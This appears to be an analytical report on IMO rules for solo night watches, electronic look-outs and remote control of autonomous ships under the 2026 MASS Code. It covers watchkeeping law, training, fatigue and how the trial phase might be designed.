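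In 1991 the IMO allowed governments to try the same arrangement in darkness, under MSC/Circ.566. About 30 ships took part, according to IBJ's *Shipowners call for IMO to withdraw solo night watch circular* (2024). The first results indicated that a lone watchkeeper was at least as safe as the usual night watch, but several governments objected. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues* reported that the IMO dropped the trials and then revived them until the end of 1997. In June 1996 the IMO called on governments to end the trials (MSC/Circ.733). In 1998 the majority rejected the practice, although some governments had reported equal safety.

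The trials had to show that an officer alone was as safe as an officer with a look-out, and 30 ships are too few to show this by counting accidents. Suppose one ship in 50 has a serious accident each year. Over two years, 30 ships would average 1.2 accidents in total. If working alone doubled the risk, the average would be 2.4, but there would still be about a 31% chance of one accident or none. Owners who volunteered a ship probably also equipped and ran it well. The favourable results were therefore weak evidence about ordinary ships, and a government worried about rare disasters had good reason to doubt them.

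After a container ship and its cargo were lost in UK waters, causing oil pollution, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency strongly advised ships against using the officer as the only look-out at night. In separate guidance, it called the practice "dangerous and irresponsible".

The ban did not end solo night watches. MAIB's investigations show that some crews log a look-out who is not there. Those watches produce no usable data because nobody admits to them unless the ship has an accident.

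### The attempt to lift the ban

In March 2023, Germany, the Netherlands and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, asked the IMO to revoke the old circulars so that new trials could be held under STCW regulation I/13. This regulation lets governments test other ways of performing a watchkeeper's duties. Such a trial must provide at least the same degree of safety as the normal rules, which is awkward because the trial is also supposed to establish whether the new method is that safe.

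The sponsors argued that new detection technology "may possibly surpass human detection capabilities". Juha Rokka, who heads the equipment maker Groke Technologies, went further and told IBJ that modern systems had disproved the original safety concerns. But he also called for further studies and trials, which suggests that those concerns have not been settled.

Owners also argued that solo watches would reduce stress. Niels van de Minkelis of the Dutch shipowners' association said that replacing the night look-out would free a crew member for daytime duties and improve seafarers' wellbeing. This could well help the person who now stands look-out at night, but not the officer, who would work the same hours and lose the only other person on the bridge, who might notice if the officer fell asleep.

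When the Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO's main safety body, debated the proposal in June 2023, opponents said that a trial needed more people on the bridge because nobody yet knew how reliable the new equipment was. Supporters replied that a risk assessment before the trial could address this, and that a decision more than 25 years old was holding back tests of autonomous ships. According to IMO's record, the committee was divided and passed the proposal to a working group.

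Seafarers' unions focused on who would supervise autonomous ships and how they would be trained. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) told the same session that it was too early to agree positions on the people involved while the social, legal and technical implications were still unclear. France, Spain and Argentina supported that statement. The ITF and South Korea also proposed minimum skills for remote operators beyond those in STCW. In a 2025 paper on training, the ITF stressed the value of maintaining crew numbers and having experienced seafarers mentor others. The unions' point about training does not depend on their interest in protecting jobs.

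In 2024 the committee sent the look-out question to its sub-committee on training and watchkeeping. The sub-committee met in February 2025 and heard differing views on the feasibility and risks of a solo night look-out, according to the draft report attached to Williams (2025), in *IMO Meeting Report*. Its only advice was that regulation I/13 applies to trials of autonomous ships.

The committee discussed the matter again in June 2025, when Mexico and other countries submitted a paper on safety and human factors. Delegates generally thought that solo watches could significantly compromise safety, especially during trials, and that the proposed precautions were not enough. One suggestion was to permit trials only under international supervision, for a limited time, with independent data collection and at least two people awake on duty. These conditions would have produced much better evidence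 than the 1990s trials, although the second person would have reduced the risk that the trial was meant to measure.

The committee did not support revising the 1991 circular at that stage. IMO recorded that the committee put the Mexican paper aside until it had finished the MASS Code. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) shows that the sub-committee's item on the human element in February 2026 covered only training programmes for autonomous ships. The Mexican paper is now on a list of documents to consider during the trial phase that follows the Code.

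Three years of meetings therefore ended in a postponement. The committee's chair said in 2025 that its guidelines for trials of autonomous ships already gave governments a framework for deciding on solo look-outs. A government could read this as permission to approve a carefully controlled trial under regulation I/13, but the circulars calling on it not to do so still stand.

### Can a camera see and hear?

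Rule 5 of the collision regulations is a further obstacle for an owner who wants to leave the bridge unattended. It requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" appropriate to the conditions. On a strict reading, "as well as" means that radar and cameras may add to human sight and hearing but cannot replace them. A looser reading starts from the rule's purpose, which is to appraise the situation and the risk of collision fully. On this reading, if cameras, microphones and software do that better than a tired person, the ship has kept a proper look-out.

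The wording favours the strict reading, although nobody drafting it in 1972 was thinking of software that identifies ships in a picture. How much the difference matters depends on where the supervisor is:

- An officer on the bridge, warned by cameras, satisfies both readings as long as the officer also looks and listens. The 2023 proposal kept an officer there, so its main obstacle was STCW.
- An operator ashore who watches live pictures and hears the sound from the ship is still using sight and hearing, though at a distance. That argument fails whenever the connection does, and delegates in 2025 were still worried about connections between ships and control rooms.
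- If the officer is asleep and only software is watching, the ship complies only on the looser reading.

STCW requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The second mate of the *Hafnia Nile* was writing reports in the chartroom, so an officer can evidently be in a permitted place and see nothing.

The MASS Code uses the same phrase to cover control rooms on shore. Regulation II/14.1.3 lets a government designate a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). An officer hundreds of miles away could then count as present. One delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this, and that the Code should not change mandatory watchkeeping rules. The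 objection is serious because a voluntary code cannot amend a convention, and another country's inspectors might not accept the designation.

### What the MASS Code requires

The committee adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships. Parts I and II contain specific provisions, while part III sets goals and leaves designers more freedom in how to meet them. The Code supplements mandatory rules such as SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety.

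Under its draft wording, the Code could cover a fully crewed ship whose software steers around traffic. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) quotes a draft sentence that would apply the Code to individual automated functions even when people on board handle others.

Every ship must have a human master, however autonomous it is. IMO's committee agreed on this principle in 2023, along with several others that guided the drafting:

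- The master need not be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else is.
- The master must have the means to intervene when necessary.
- Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any time.
- Only one remote operations centre may be responsible for a ship at any time.

In 2025 the industry association One Sea questioned whether the master must always be on board when other people are. The committee did not support its proposals, and delegates recalled an earlier decision that the master must be on board to protect those people and exercise overriding authority. The master of a crewed semi-autonomous vessel therefore remains responsible on board, whatever the software or an operator ashore is doing.

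The principle about intervening covers the means of doing so, such as controls and a connection. It does not ensure that the master is awake, knows what the other ships are doing or has enough time to act. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had every means of intervening for 33 hours but did not.

### What the Code leaves open

**Ships per operator.** The committee accepted in 2023 that one master ashore might be responsible for several ships under certain conditions, but it did not settle what those were. Two years later, some delegates argued for leaving the question until the Code was in use. It was sensible to leave a number out of the Code, because the simulator experiments show little about a safe maximum. But a government approving a control room now has to choose a number itself, using the same limited evidence.

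STCW, the convention on training and watchkeeping standards, covers people serving on board. In 2023 a working group took the view that it does not apply to masters and operators ashore, so the MASS Code would have to contain all the training requirements for them. The adopted Code requires much less. Under Regulation II/14.1.2, a government may consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for people in a remote operations centre. Guidance is planned for the trial phase, and mandatory standards for later.

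The committee had reason to wait, since it is hard to write a syllabus for a job whose duties are undecided. Some delegates also feared that separate standards in a voluntary code would create two classes of seafarer and operator. Meanwhile, two governments could certify operators with very different training for the same work. Governments could already try out the system that the ITF and the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology have described for assessing how well operators work with each other and with the automation.

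**Fatigue.** STCW's minimum rest hours do not automatically protect an operator ashore. National labour law may well be stricter, as few countries would let a control-room worker do the 91 hours a week that STCW permits. But limits on weekly hours do little to reduce fatigue from monotony or from working at 0400. In 2023, France asked for the IMO and the International Labour Organization to clarify which labour law covers remote operators. BIMCO's *HTW 12* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the IMO's HTW sub-committee started new work on fatigue and hours of work and rest for crews at sea.

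While drafting the Code, the committee moved the provisions on designing systems around people into the chapter on system design, which is a reasonable place for them. But when Saudi Arabia proposed that the Code cover how people interact with automation, the committee preferred to consider this during the trial phase. Researchers have studied how people supervise automation since at least the 1980s, so a lack of evidence from ships did not justify leaving out the subject altogether. The Code could, for example, have required owners to show that a supervisor can understand the situation within the time the system allows.

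### Which arrangements are possible now?

| Arrangement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officer supervises from the bridge alone by day | Allowed on conditions |
| Officer supervises from the bridge at night, with a look-out | Allowed |
| Officer supervises alone at night, with an electronic look-out | Not allowed in normal service; a trial is arguable under regulation I/13, against the circulars |
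| Nobody keeps watch, and an officer is on call | Conflicts with STCW and, on the strict reading, with Rule 5 |
| Operator ashore supervises one ship | Possible if the ship's government approves it under the voluntary Code, though other countries may disagree |
| Operator ashore supervises several ships | Accepted in principle, with conditions unsettled |

An owner might try to combine two of these arrangements by having an operator ashore keep the watch while the officers on board sleep. If the government designated the control room as part of the bridge, the owner could argue that the bridge was never unattended. This would probably be easier to defend than relying on software alone, because a person would still be looking and listening. But the operator would then have the 0400 watch, with the usual difficulties of monitoring at night.

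The rules regulate whether a person is present much more strictly than whether that person can do the job. An officer who is idle while software steers the ship has the clearest legal position of anyone in the table, provided there is a look-out at night, but research on attention gives good reason to worry about that arrangement. An officer sleeping on call might supervise better when needed, but the rules don't allow it. Caution about new arrangements is justified while the evidence is so thin, but the familiar one is not necessarily safe.

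### The trial phase

The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the Code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested bringing the Code into force in 2036. The working group called 2032 ambitious but kept that date.

Training standards may take longer. The wider revision of STCW began with a list of over 500 gaps, and Williams reported that its planned completion had slipped from 2027 to early 2031. The committee later endorsed a plan to speed up the revision. If that plan fails, governments could adopt a mandatory code for autonomous ships before they finish revising STCW.

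Before then, the IMO wants to learn from ships that use the voluntary Code, in what it calls an experience-building phase. The committee agreed to this phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to design it. The committee left the design to its December 2026 session, five months after the Code took effect. The draft agenda for that session included a reporting template, the data that ships should report and the specifications for a central database.

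Governments and industry had sent in proposals for the May session. Japan suggested a standard form with three categories of feedback, and South Korea suggested a three-stage process like the one the IMO used for its ballast water convention. One Sea wanted standard data, strict deadlines and a record of barriers to the technology. Delegates said the phase should also cover the human element and the skills that masters and remote operators need, without becoming too burdensome.

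A useful template would record every handover, not only those that ended in accidents or near misses. Each entry should give the times of the alarm and the response, what the supervisor had been doing and how many ships they were supervising.

The IMO could use such records to answer some questions quickly. If 20 ships each called their supervisor twice a week, they would produce 300 calls in seven and a half weeks. If the supervisor responded in time to all of them, the IMO could be 95% confident that fewer than about one call in 100 gets a late response in similar conditions. Finding dangers that the system failed to detect would require independent checks of radar and camera recordings.

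Some crews would also have to wear sleep monitors on voyages with and without automation to show whether it reduces officers' fatigue. The solo look-out trials of the 1990s tested whether one person was as safe as two. A new trial could also compare how well rested the look-outs were.
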